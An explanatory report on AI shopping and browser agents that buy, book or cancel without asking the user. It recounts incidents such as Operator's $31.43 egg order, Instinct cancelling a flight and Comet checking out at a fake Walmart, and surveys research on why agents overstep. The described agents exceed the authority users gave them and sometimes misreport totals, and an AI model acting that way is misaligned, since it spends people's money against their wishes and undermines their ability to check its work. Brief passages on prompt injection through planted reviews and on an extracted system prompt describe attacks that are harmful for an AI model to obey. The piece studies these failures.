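# AI shopping and browser agents that buy without the user's confirmation

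## How does an AI agent buy something, and when should it ask?

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for products or services, chooses among them and may order them for a user. Many shopping agents are browser agents, which use ordinary websites by reading pages, clicking and typing much as a customer would. Until early 2025, most of these agents were available only to software developers. That January, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an agent called Operator to American subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and showed it shopping for groceries, looking for concert tickets and booking a restaurant table.

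Within weeks of Operator's release, a user asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without checking with the user. Other agents have since placed orders, made bookings and cancelled trips for people who only wanted information. This section explains what an agent does between the request and the order, and when it should stop and ask.

### Screenshots and clicks

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop in which the model inside Operator works. Software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's input. The model writes out reasoning about the current screen, earlier screens and its past actions, chooses a next step, and issues a command to click, scroll or type. The browser responds, and a new screenshot shows the result. The loop repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or that it needs something from the user.

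*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the instructions OpenAI gave Operator, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had extracted. In the list of commands, a click is little more than a position on the screen and a choice of mouse button, so the command that enlarges a photograph of a toaster has the same form as the command that buys the toaster. An agent that is supposed to stop before buying has to work out from a picture of the page, which may be new to it, that the next click will spend money.

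Newer browser agents also read the code behind the page, but they still mostly act by scripted clicks. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other merchants, calls this slow and expensive in *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026). Its more relevant complaint here is that many checkouts require the buyer's explicit consent before an order can go through, but an agent that works by clicking has no structured way to receive that requirement. Shopify's remedy is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a shop's page offer the agent a list of named tools, such as one that searches the catalogue and one that places the order. In the company's own benchmark, the tools completed a checkout in 60 attempts out of 60, at 10.3 seconds each. Ordinary browser automation took 27.4 seconds and succeeded 56 times, which suggests that agents can usually complete a checkout without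 the tools.

### From search to order

Shopify's technical guide to this system, *Web MCP tools*, is a useful outline of an online order because each stage has its own tools. Suppose someone wants a kettle.

The agent first searches, opening product pages and comparing prices, which changes nothing in the world. Next it may put a kettle in the basket. The user or the agent can easily take the kettle out again, and one of Shopify's tools empties the basket. The total at this stage is an estimate. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* describes the basket as a place for long, exploratory sessions, before the buyer has committed to anything.

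At the checkout, the agent fills in the address, delivery method, any discount code and means of payment. The user can still change all of these or walk away, although the shop may already have some personal details that are harder to take back. The final total appears only at this stage, and a $30 kettle may cost $41 with delivery and tax. The next stage is the order step, which is the click or command, such as "Place order", that commits the user to pay.

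Once an agent has placed an order, undoing it depends on other people. Shopify's list of tools for storefronts includes one that empties a basket but none that cancels a placed order. The closest one opens the order history, where the shopper can check status and tracking. A shopper can usually return a kettle, though it takes some trouble and they may have to pay the postage, but they can't return a hot meal. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on its Operator agent, lists an incorrect item in a food delivery order among the test mistakes that were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, alongside an email to the wrong person.

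The natural time to ask for confirmation is therefore after the final total appears and before the order step. A confirmation is a question from the agent or its software that the user must answer before the agent continues. If the question comes when the kettle enters the basket, the user approves a price that may still change. If it comes at every stage, the user answers four or five questions to buy one kettle, and the agent saves them little effort. Some shops have a one-click button on the product page that skips the basket and the review page. There the agent has to ask much earlier, before a click that looks like a middle step.

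### Why a login usually brings the card with it

Most shops let a returning customer store a card and an address, so the next order takes a click or two. Any agent that works in the customer's account can order just as easily. Shopify's tools, for example, act on the shopper's live session, and Shopify says that changes an agent makes to the basket behave like the shopper's own. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that saved addresses and Shop Pay, Shopify's stored-payment service, are available once the shopper signs in.

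According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent asks the user to take over the browser to type a password or card number, and it takes no screenshots of what the user enters. This protects the card number well, but it does much less to protect the user's money if the shop already has the card on file. After the user takes over once to log in, the checkout page may offer the stored card and a button, so nobody has to type a card number.

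Platformer's launch-week review, *OpenAI launches its agent*, describes asking Operator to help buy groceries on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Operator began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, although the reviewer lived in San Francisco. The reviewer took over, logged in, picked the usual shop and handed the browser back. Operator then added bananas, seltzer and raspberries to the basket. The whole process took 15 minutes. The reviewer also asked for the price of an Uber to the airport, but Uber required a login to show a fare, so a request for information put the agent inside an account normally used to order rides.

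The same review points out that Operator used its own browser, which started with no logins. This was tiresome for the user, but it meant the agent could reach only the accounts the user had deliberately opened to it. An agent that works in the user's everyday browser starts with access to every shop where the user is still logged in.

Shopify lists several steps that an agent may have to leave to the buyer, including a Shop Pay login, a payment challenge and a review step. Whether an agent encounters one depends on the shop and the payment method, so a user can't count on that happening.

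### Checkout inside a chat

A user can also buy something inside a chatbot conversation, without an agent clicking through a shop's website. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's shopping suggestions at first only linked to merchants' sites, where the user had to complete the purchase. In September 2025 OpenAI added Instant Checkout. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user taps "Buy", confirms the order, shipping and payment details, and completes the purchase in the chat. OpenAI's developer guide *Key concepts* explains that ChatGPT displays the checkout, while the merchant's own systems accept or decline the order and charge the card.

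A browser agent can place an order itself, but with Instant Checkout, ordinary software displays a button and a person presses it to buy. The model may still recommend a bad pair of boots, but the purchase doesn't depend on the model to identify when confirmation is needed.

By March 2026 OpenAI had pulled back from Instant Checkout, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The article also reports that Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than for those that sent the customer to its website. In Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026), OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would now use their own checkouts.

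User approval returned in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, a service that lets OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, help with purchases. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase goes through a security check and the agent does not see the card details. So far, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the service.

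### Permission to buy

Purchase authority is the user's permission to buy, with whatever limits the user has set on item, price, seller and time. An agent in a logged-in account may be able to buy anything in the shop without having the authority to do so.

A user can also give an agent broad authority in advance. If someone tells an agent to reorder dishwasher tablets whenever a certain shop sells them for under $12, it would be odd to call an order within those limits a failure merely because the agent did not ask again. The prompt OpenAI shows for one test of general computer use, unrelated to shopping, gave the model "full authority to execute any action without my permission". Few shoppers would go that far, but a user can sincerely grant that much authority.

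More often, the wording doesn't make clear whether the user wants the agent to buy something. In one sample request that OpenAI used to test Operator's model, the user asks it to check whether the retailer Target has a deal on a brand of soda, says they want the watermelon flavour if so, and adds "get me the type of deal that comes with this". A person could read that as a request to buy the soda, but OpenAI listed it as an example of finding information.

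Two clearer failures are unrequested and unchecked purchases. An unrequested purchase is an order that an agent places when the user asked only for information or preparation. For example, a woman asks her agent what a new vacuum cleaner filter would cost, and the agent orders one without any authority to buy. In an unchecked purchase, the user did ask for the order, but the agent places it without first showing the final item, price or seller. For example, a man tells his agent to order the usual cat food. The usual seller has run out, so the agent buys the same bag from a reseller at twice the price without giving him a chance to see that the terms have changed.

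A purchase may also go wrong because of text planted on a page by a third party. Suppose a student asks an agent to compare desk lamps, and one customer review contains an instruction for AI assistants to order a particular lamp at once. If the agent orders it, this is prompt injection, which OpenAI defines as a model mistakenly following untrusted instructions in its input. Shopify therefore advises developers to have their agents treat text from merchants and third parties as data.

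The concern here is purchases that the user did not request or did not check. Both can happen on an honest website with no attacker involved. Defending agents against planted text is a large field of its own, so a steered purchase like the student's lamp matters here only where it exposes a missing confirmation. If the agent had asked about the final order, the student could have refused the lamp, and OpenAI's safety report counts confirmations among the "speed bumps" for attackers.

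### Operator's rule at launch

When OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, it said the agent "should ask for approval" before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order. The rule makes no exception for small sums.

In its safety report, OpenAI sorted the tasks users might request and the actions involved by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In its example, the agent buys a pair of shoes by searching for them, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI identified the last step as the risky one that requires a safeguard, because the wrong shoes would inconvenience and frustrate the user. Asking the user first was meant to let them double-check the work "before it becomes permanent", according to OpenAI's technical announcement. OpenAI thought asking was too weak a safeguard for some tasks, and it barred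 Operator from buying or selling stocks altogether.

OpenAI relied on the model to follow the rule. It trained the model to ask for confirmation and repeated the requirement in the standing instructions that Willison reproduced. These call for a final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, and they list purchases as the first example. The next line reads, "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." That is sensible enough, for the reasons the kettle example shows, but it means that Operator could reach a checkout page, logged in and with a full basket, without having asked whether the user wanted to buy anything. From there, the main protection against an unwanted order was a single confirmation question that the model had to ask.

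## Which purchases have agents made without approval?

The best-documented unapproved purchase is Operator's order of eggs in February 2025, because the user published his request and the bill, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. Later stories involve Instinct, an assistant that people use by text message; Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity; and OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers. The evidence for these ranges from a controlled test to a comment by an anonymous developer.

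### Eggs for $31.43

The user was Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist who described the incident in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had been trying Operator on everyday errands for about a week when he gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

Fowler gave Operator the logins it needed to search grocery delivery services, without realising that this also let it use the credit cards he had saved there.

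Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to Instacart and clicked around without messaging him, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. He wondered how to stop it and whether the agent might buy more. The eggs arrived at his door.

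Operator did report the order in its own window, but only after placing it. It never asked for permission.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the price on Mercato. Delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), a tip ($3), priority delivery ($3) and a bag (25 cents) brought the total to $31.43. Fowler could not tell why Operator chose these eggs after finding cheaper ones. Mercato might also have charged for delivery, so its total might not have been much lower, but Operator did not compare the two totals. Operator did decline an offer of an Instacart membership.

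Fowler did not ask Operator to place the order, and OpenAI did not claim that he had. Someone could argue that he had partly authorised it by sharing his address and logins and telling Operator to add more eggs to a basket. But Operator needed the address and logins for the search, and a user can empty a basket without buying anything. Fowler had also asked for more eggs only to check a price, while Operator was looking at a different shop.

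### The wrong total

Operator told Fowler that the order had come to $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. He suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because no combination of the charges he listed adds up to $19.68.

Operator also misread a price in the same set of tests. Fowler asked it to go into his account with Comcast, his internet provider, and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". It reported a plan for $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68, so he checked the browser window and saw that Operator had missed a minus sign and the plan was $13 less than his current one.

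These misreadings matter because an agent usually writes its own confirmation question. If Operator had stopped at the Instacart checkout and asked whether to spend $19.68 on eggs, it would have given Fowler a chance to refuse, but he could also have approved a price that was wrong by more than a third.

In the Comcast errand, Fowler again asked Operator to find something while it was working inside an account where it might have committed him to a new contract, but it only reported back. When he asked for the full price, it gave the right total and noted that the plan would go up by $16 after an introductory period. So Operator did not always treat a request to find something as permission to buy it, and any explanation of the egg purchase has to account for that.

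### What OpenAI admitted

When Fowler told OpenAI about the eggs, the company said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was "actively examining why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other missed confirmations, although the company gave no number and did not say whether any had led to a purchase. OpenAI added that it had started tightening its confirmation requirements and improving how Operator detects ambiguous situations in which it should ask.

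OpenAI has not published a log of the session or explained the cause. The model writes out its reasoning before each click, so a log might show whether Operator interpreted Fowler's request as an instruction to buy the eggs, mistook the order button for an intermediate step, or recognised the order step and went ahead anyway. Without a log, Fowler could reconstruct only some of what happened.

The story has since appeared in several other places, but they all rely on Fowler's account. The NZ Herald reprinted the article. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists only Fowler's report and dates the purchase to 7 February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's release. The entry also classifies the case as "Lack of capability or robustness", but software assigned that label, and nobody had examined the session. Fowler's account is credible because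 he quoted his request and itemised the bill, and the company responsible agreed that its agent had made a mistake.

### Instinct and the cancelled flight

Instinct acts for its users on many services besides grocery shops. Its maker, the startup Spear Street Technology, was admitting users only by invitation in August 2026. Users text Instinct on iMessage or WhatsApp and can connect it to their email, calendar, password manager and credit card. When a service has no direct software connection, Instinct reads the screen, clicks buttons and fills in forms, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that it also phones restaurants. The agent makes these bookings by speaking to whoever answers, so there is no "Place order" button at which other software could stop it.

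Investors liked this independence. When Instinct raised money at a $2.5 billion valuation, the travel industry publication Skift described it as able to book and rebook trips "without a single manual step." By the end of September, Instinct's valuation was $10 billion.

In mid-September, Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collected several users' accounts of actions they had not wanted. One user who had asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight wrote on X that it had cancelled the flight. According to the article, Instinct allegedly did so while trying to display the terms, before it had shown what cancelling would cost.

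Like Operator when it bought the eggs, this agent was asked for information and instead took a step with financial consequences, though the step was a cancellation rather than a purchase. A cancellation may also be harder to put right than an unwanted delivery of eggs, which the user can still eat. Someone who loses a seat may forfeit part of the fare and then have to buy another seat at a higher price. The article does not say what this user paid or recovered.

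In the second story, a man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after Instinct booked a restaurant table that he says he had not authorised. Direct Message News calls the charge a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in the text, so it is unclear whether he missed the booking or cancelled it. It is also unclear what he had asked for. If he wanted only restaurant suggestions, Instinct made a booking he had not requested. If he asked for a table and Instinct accepted a $200 penalty without showing it to him, the case resembles a purchase that the user requested but could not check first.

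In another case, Business Insider reported that the restaurant booking service Resy temporarily suspended a user's account after Instinct bombarded it with reservation attempts. The user may well have wanted a table, so the case doesn't establish that the agent booked without permission. But the suspension harmed the user in a way that no refund would cover.

Direct Message News is a weak source for these incidents. Its commentary retells posts and other outlets' articles, and three anecdotes cannot support its conclusion about the failures, "They are the product". The flight and restaurant stories trace back to users' posts that each describe a specific action. They are credible, but the evidence for the egg purchase is much better.

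### An unapproved email and two hotel searches

Spear Street's known reply came after a different complaint. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected her account. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

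According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Spear Street said that it took its first users' security worries seriously and had changed Instinct to stop it from doing certain things. This response is much less informative than OpenAI's reply to Fowler, since it does not identify those things and neither confirms nor denies the stories about the flight and the restaurant.

Yang recounts in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* that the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and that it offered to fill out the booking form for him. Zhao found the exchange unsettling, but offering to fill out a form does not count as making an unapproved purchase.

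An agent can also nearly complete a booking, then stop for a reason largely unrelated to permission. A writer for 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, a trade newsletter, told an agent, "Find me somewhere to stay in Rome." The agent compared reviews and availability, went to Booking.com and continued until it needed card details, then paused and asked the writer to enter them "for privacy reasons".

That pause prevented an unapproved booking, but the agent stopped to protect the card number and gave no sign of doubting that the writer wanted the room. The writer had asked it to find a place, and it had gone on to the payment step. If Booking.com had already had the card on file, as Instacart had Fowler's, the agent might have had no reason to stop.

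### An Apple Watch from a fake Walmart

In August 2025 Nati Tal and Shaked Chen, researchers at the security company Guardio, tested how the AI browser Comet would handle common scams. They used Lovable, an AI tool for building websites, to make a convincing copy of Walmart's online shop, with an Apple Watch for sale. Then they told Comet, "Buy me an Apple Watch."

According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Comet then scanned the page's code, found the watch, added it to the basket and filled in the payment details, all without asking for confirmation. In several runs it completed the purchase unaided, but in some it paused or asked the user to enter something by hand.

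Apostol (2025) describes the same test in *Agentic AI Browser Vulnerabilities Expose Critical Security Gaps and Unprecedented Risks* but mentions only the completed purchase. Someone who read only that article would probably conclude that Comet always bought the watch. Neither account gives the number of runs, so "several" could mean three out of four or three out of thirty.

Apple Watches come in many versions at very different prices. The user's instruction gave Comet some authority to buy one but did not specify a version, price or seller. Comet chose all three and paid without showing the user its choices. At the real Walmart, the user would presumably have received a watch, but the same order would still have gone through without the user checking it.

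The fake shop shows why a confirmation request should include the seller's actual web address. A person who saw an unfamiliar address beside the word "Walmart" might have backed out. The shop's name alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that has mistaken the shop for Walmart will probably call it Walmart when it asks. Comet included Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous sites, but the service didn't block any of the scam pages in Guardio's tests.

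In another Guardio test, Comet followed instructions in hidden text on a page. The watch test needed no hidden instructions because Comet was carrying out the user's own request.

Guardio's test is good evidence that Comet could complete a checkout without confirmation in the summer of 2025, but poor evidence of how often it did so. Guardio also sells protection against online scams, so it benefits from alarming results. The researchers controlled the shop, so no customer lost money. Perplexity had not replied publicly when CyberInsider published its article.

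### OpenClaw and the $8,000 courses

The story with the largest sum, which involves OpenClaw, has the least evidence behind it. OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone can download, change and run on their own machine. According to The Star (2026), experts warned that it was unpredictable, and many people bought cheap Mac Minis to run it where it could not damage anything important. A separate computer protects the user's files, but the agent can still spend their money if it can use a browser with a saved card.

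*OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, a post by Sujith on a website for programmers, describes an OpenClaw agent that supposedly spent over $8,000 on courses without asking. According to the post, a user had asked the agent to look for material on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems, and the agent had access to a browser with stored payment details. In a quotation dated February 2026, an unnamed developer says the agent bought ten courses at $600 to $1,200 each. The developer found out when the bank sent an alert.

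The figures are possible, since ten courses at those prices would cost between $6,000 and $12,000. But the post gives two versions of the user's request to the agent, one to "find learning resources" and one to find courses and "enroll in top-rated ones".

The difference matters because in the first version the agent made ten unrequested purchases, while in the second the user had asked it to enrol. The dispute in the second version is about whether that request covered paid courses and how much the agent could spend. Sujith calls the report "confirmed" but cites only a Reddit forum, with no link or username. The post is laid out like an incident report, with a table of root causes, but has no receipt, course provider or log that would let anyone check those causes.

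The story should therefore count as unconfirmed. It is plausible, because OpenClaw can run in a browser with a saved card and other agents have completed checkouts without asking. But that doesn't show that it happened.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and uses AI to write summaries, so its entries do not necessarily add evidence beyond the news reports. One entry, *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), states that agents like OpenClaw have made unauthorised purchases and mentions incidents in Taiwan, but it identifies no buyer, seller or amount.

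An earlier entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Bypass Smartphone Security, Causing Financial Harm* (2025), is worse because it contradicts itself. Its summary states that users lost money when agents on their phones gained control of apps. The explanation below states that no actual harm has occurred, then discusses emotional disconnection and "digital AI partners", which seem to belong to another story. A researcher who counted entries in the monitor would count this as a case of financial harm. The OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views.

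### How strong is each case?

A convincing case would include the user's exact request, a record of what the agent bought, and confirmation from the company that runs the agent. Only the egg purchase has all three. The request matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the agent bought something the user didn't ask for or the user regretted an order.

The table covers the reported purchases and bookings, together with the cancelled flight.

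| Date | Product | Request | Action | Cost | Quality of source | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Operator | Find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery | Ordered a dozen eggs on Instacart | $31.43 | Strong: first-hand account with the request and an itemised bill | OpenAI admitted a mistake |
| August 2025 | Comet | Buy an Apple Watch | Completed checkout at a fake shop in several runs | None; researchers ran the shop | Good on what happened, but the number of runs is missing | No public reply at the time of the report |
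| February 2026 | OpenClaw | Two conflicting versions | Allegedly bought about ten courses | Over $8,000 | Very weak: anonymous comment, retold without a link | None reported |
| Reported September 2026 | Instinct | Look up a flight's cancellation terms | Cancelled the flight | Not reported | Moderate: a user's post, retold second-hand | General statement about users' concerns |
| Reported September 2026 | Instinct | Not reported | Booked a restaurant table | $200 | Moderate: a user's post, retold second-hand, with two names for the fee | General statement about users' concerns |

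### Why these cases give no rate

These cases cannot show how often agents buy things without approval. Five cases would be alarming out of 500 shopping requests, but close to negligible out of 50 million. A percentage should be based only on tasks in which the agent was able to pay and the user had not already approved the order, and the number of those tasks is harder to find than the total.

Instinct says that 40% of users have shared credit card information after three weeks, according to Sacra. This figure doesn't show how many errands they gave the agent, or how many of those were only requests for information. It is also an incomplete count of the people at risk. Operator bought eggs with a card that Fowler had saved at a shop, and an Instinct user who shares only a shop login could be in the same position.

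The number of unapproved purchases is uncertain too. Fowler writes for a newspaper and Stanton founded an investment firm, so each had an audience for a complaint. Someone else who receives an unwanted $9 phone cable may return it or keep it without reporting it, and others may never notice the charge. Counts can also be too high, because users may misremember what they typed and one story can appear in several databases.

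Shops and banks can't easily tell whether a user authorised an agent's purchase. Fortune (2026) points out that a retailer may recognise which company provides an agent without identifying the particular agent, while the payment service may label the same customer differently. Investigators who match the records can find the transaction, but they still need evidence that the user authorised the agent to carry out that task. Fowler's Instacart order, for example, would have shown his own account, address and card, but not that he had asked only for a price.

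The companies that run agents are in a better position to find unapproved purchases if they keep both the user's request and the agent's clicks. They could look for sessions in which someone asked for information and the agent placed an order. Somebody would still have to decide what each user meant, and people would disagree about requests like the one about a deal on soda at Target.

A change in the number of reports over time would also be hard to interpret. More people are giving agents a way to pay, for instance through ChatGPT Wallet (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*), so reports could increase even if each agent became more careful. An agent's absence from the table doesn't show that it is safe, since it may have fewer users. To measure a failure rate, researchers have to give an agent a known set of tasks and count how often it fails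 to ask before buying.

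## Why would an agent take "find" or "compare" as permission to buy?

OpenAI has not published a cause for the egg purchase, and Spear Street has not explained the cancelled flight, so any account of why these agents acted is an inference. Researchers have tested how other agents respond to questions, vague requests and confusing pages, mostly outside live shops, and their results make some explanations more likely than others.

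Five causes are plausible: ambiguous language, training that rewards finished tasks, totals that appear only at checkout, pages that the agent misreads, and limits that the agent loses track of or interprets too loosely. More than one could contribute to the same purchase.

### Four ways to ask for a table

A user who asks an agent to "find" something may or may not want it to commit to anything. Here are four messages someone might send to an agent that can book restaurants.

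| Request | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|
| "Find me a table for two on Friday at eight." | A booking |
| "Find me a place that has a table for two on Friday at eight." | A suggestion, or possibly a booking |
| "Find out if Rossi's has a table for two on Friday at eight." | An answer |
| "Find me a table for two on Friday at eight, but ask before you book." | A booking that is ready to approve |

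People judge how much a request allows by its verb and by how serious a mistake would be. A human assistant asked to "find me a table" would be expected to book one, not just list what's free, because a restaurant booking is usually free and easy to cancel. The same assistant wouldn't sign a lease after hearing "find me a flat". An agent that has learned that "find me" often means "get me" could apply that reading to groceries and spend the user's money.

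Fowler's requests fit this explanation fairly well. Operator bought the eggs that he told it to "find". For the internet plan he used "see if you can find", which is closer to a question, and Operator only reported back. These were only two requests on different websites, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents that operate phones, offers a rule for such cases. An agent may fill in a detail that the user left out, but it may not add a new operation. If the user wants a hotel's address in a calendar event, the agent can look up the address in the booking confirmation. It can't forward the itinerary to someone, even if the confirmation contains an instruction to do so. Under this rule, the brand of eggs is a missing detail and placing the order is a new operation. The rule helps less with "find me a table", because people can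 reasonably disagree about whether the request already includes the booking.

The clearest experiment on whether agents treat questions as permission to act comes from programming. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had an AI model play the programmer from there. In one test, the simulated programmer asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

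When the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek made the change and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited a file.

These figures probably overstate the serious cases. A human reviewer agreed with the AI judge on 7 of 10 sampled sessions. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the judge's rules also counted. Edits are also easier to undo than orders, so an agent might edit a file without clear permission but not spend money without it.

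Users complain about this kind of behaviour, but it is a small part of what they report. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort the failures described in 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in coding. Agents that started acting when their role was to advise accounted for 0.8% of the reported failures, and agents that went beyond the scope of a task accounted for 7.5%. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often such failures happen per task.

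If language is the main cause, small changes in wording should greatly change how often the agent buys. "Find the cheapest eggs and tell me the price" should lead to far fewer orders than "find me the cheapest eggs". The agent's reasoning before the order should also show that it read the request as an instruction to buy.

### Training that ends with a purchase

A model can also learn to treat buying as the natural end of a shopping task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If only purchases score well, the training doesn't teach the model when to stop before buying.

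*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an influential environment of this kind, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions. The researchers showed crowd workers a product and asked them to write a command telling a shopping agent to find it. One worker wrote, "Can you find me a pair of black-and-blue sneaker", and added that they should suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. Another instruction begins "I want to find white blackout shades".

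The agent can search, open products, read descriptions, choose options and click "Buy". That last click ends the attempt and produces the score:

score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match is low if the agent buys the wrong kind of product, and the price point is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys hard-soled sneakers that are right in every other way scores 3 out of 4, but it scores 0 if it finds the perfect pair and doesn't click "Buy". The agent also has no action for reporting what it found or asking the shopper a question.

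The researchers first taught a model to imitate human shoppers and then trained it further on this score, which taught it to buy sooner and check less. The average attempt shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the model looked at fewer products before buying. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, although it chose the right size or colour less often.

Treating every request as an instruction to buy makes sense inside WebShop, where every simulated shopper wants to buy. It becomes a problem only if a model carries that habit over to someone who just wants a price. No public evidence connects WebShop with Operator, and OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation, which should have made unconfirmed purchases less likely.

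Moonshot has come closest to blaming training for this sort of behaviour. According to Lim and Neo, the company reported that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive when a user's intent was ambiguous, and speculated that training on long tasks was responsible. That guess deserves some weight because Moonshot developed the model.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no tendency for agents that finish more tasks to overstep more often, although a simple version of the training explanation would predict one. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks, including some in shopping and travel. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs.

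Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. Combinations that finished between 93% and 97% of tasks overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. This counts against the simple version of the training explanation, but it doesn't rule out training as a cause. All four models may have had similar training, in which case comparing them would not reveal its effect.

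An agent's standing instructions can also push it towards buying, without any special training. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models shopping tasks in which the user's own message was neutral, such as a request for a hoodie in size M. In the system prompt, the developer's text that a model receives before the user's message, the researchers told the models that the user had delegated the purchase and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. When the researchers instead asked the model to suggest an option, it stopped at a recommendation.

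The researchers also asked 15 people to play the shopper and choose the furthest step they would allow without being asked. Under the delegating prompt, the models went ahead in 39% to 87% of the cases that a person had not cleared for automatic purchase. Because that prompt told the models to buy, the result doesn't show whether they misread "find". It does mean that two agents built on the same model could treat the same message differently because of text the user never sees.

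Training or standing instructions of this kind should make an agent more likely to place an order across many different wordings of a request. To test the effect of training alone, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same shop and give only one of them points for stopping with a good answer. If that copy then placed fewer unrequested orders than the other, the difference would be due to the scoring.

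### Prices that appear only at the checkout

On the bill that Fowler published in The Washington Post, the extra charges came to more than the price of the eggs. An agent that compared only shelf prices could easily recommend the shop with the higher total.

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) notes that some information, such as a vendor's price estimate, is available only by interacting with the site. To compare delivered prices at three grocery shops, an agent may have to fill a basket and enter the address at each one. It then has three checkouts open, each with an order button, so it is closer to an accidental purchase than it would be after a less thorough comparison.

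Going to checkout to learn the total explains how an agent reaches the purchase button, but not why it clicks it. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the egg purchase. If Operator went to Instacart's checkout to learn the total, it should have reported that total, but the figure it gave Fowler was far too low. It may have misread the page or taken the figure from an earlier screen, before all the fees appeared.

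If hidden totals lead agents to place unrequested orders, agents should place fewer of them at shops that show delivery costs beside the product. A researcher could test this on a copy of a shop by moving the full total to the product page and changing nothing else.

### Buttons that do more than they seem to

A button marked "Cancel booking" might open a page with the fees and a second button on one airline's website, but cancel the booking at once on another. An agent looking for the cancellation terms could reasonably click either. If Instinct cancelled the flight by clicking such a button, its mistake was about what the button would do, rather than what the user wanted.

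*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes how a click can be a sensible step in the task and still have a result the user didn't authorise, because of an option already selected or the stage the page has reached. For example, Operator may have chosen the tip and priority delivery on Fowler's order, or Instacart may have preselected them.

Agents do misread pages. Operator missed a minus sign the same week it bought the eggs. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists wrong or premature clicks among the reasons people interrupted an agent, for instance when it picked a location filter before finishing a product search. Besides screenshots and code, agents may read a page's accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the page, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025). The tree helps with a minus sign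 that is hard to see, but less with a button labelled "Continue", which is as vague there as in the screenshot or the code.
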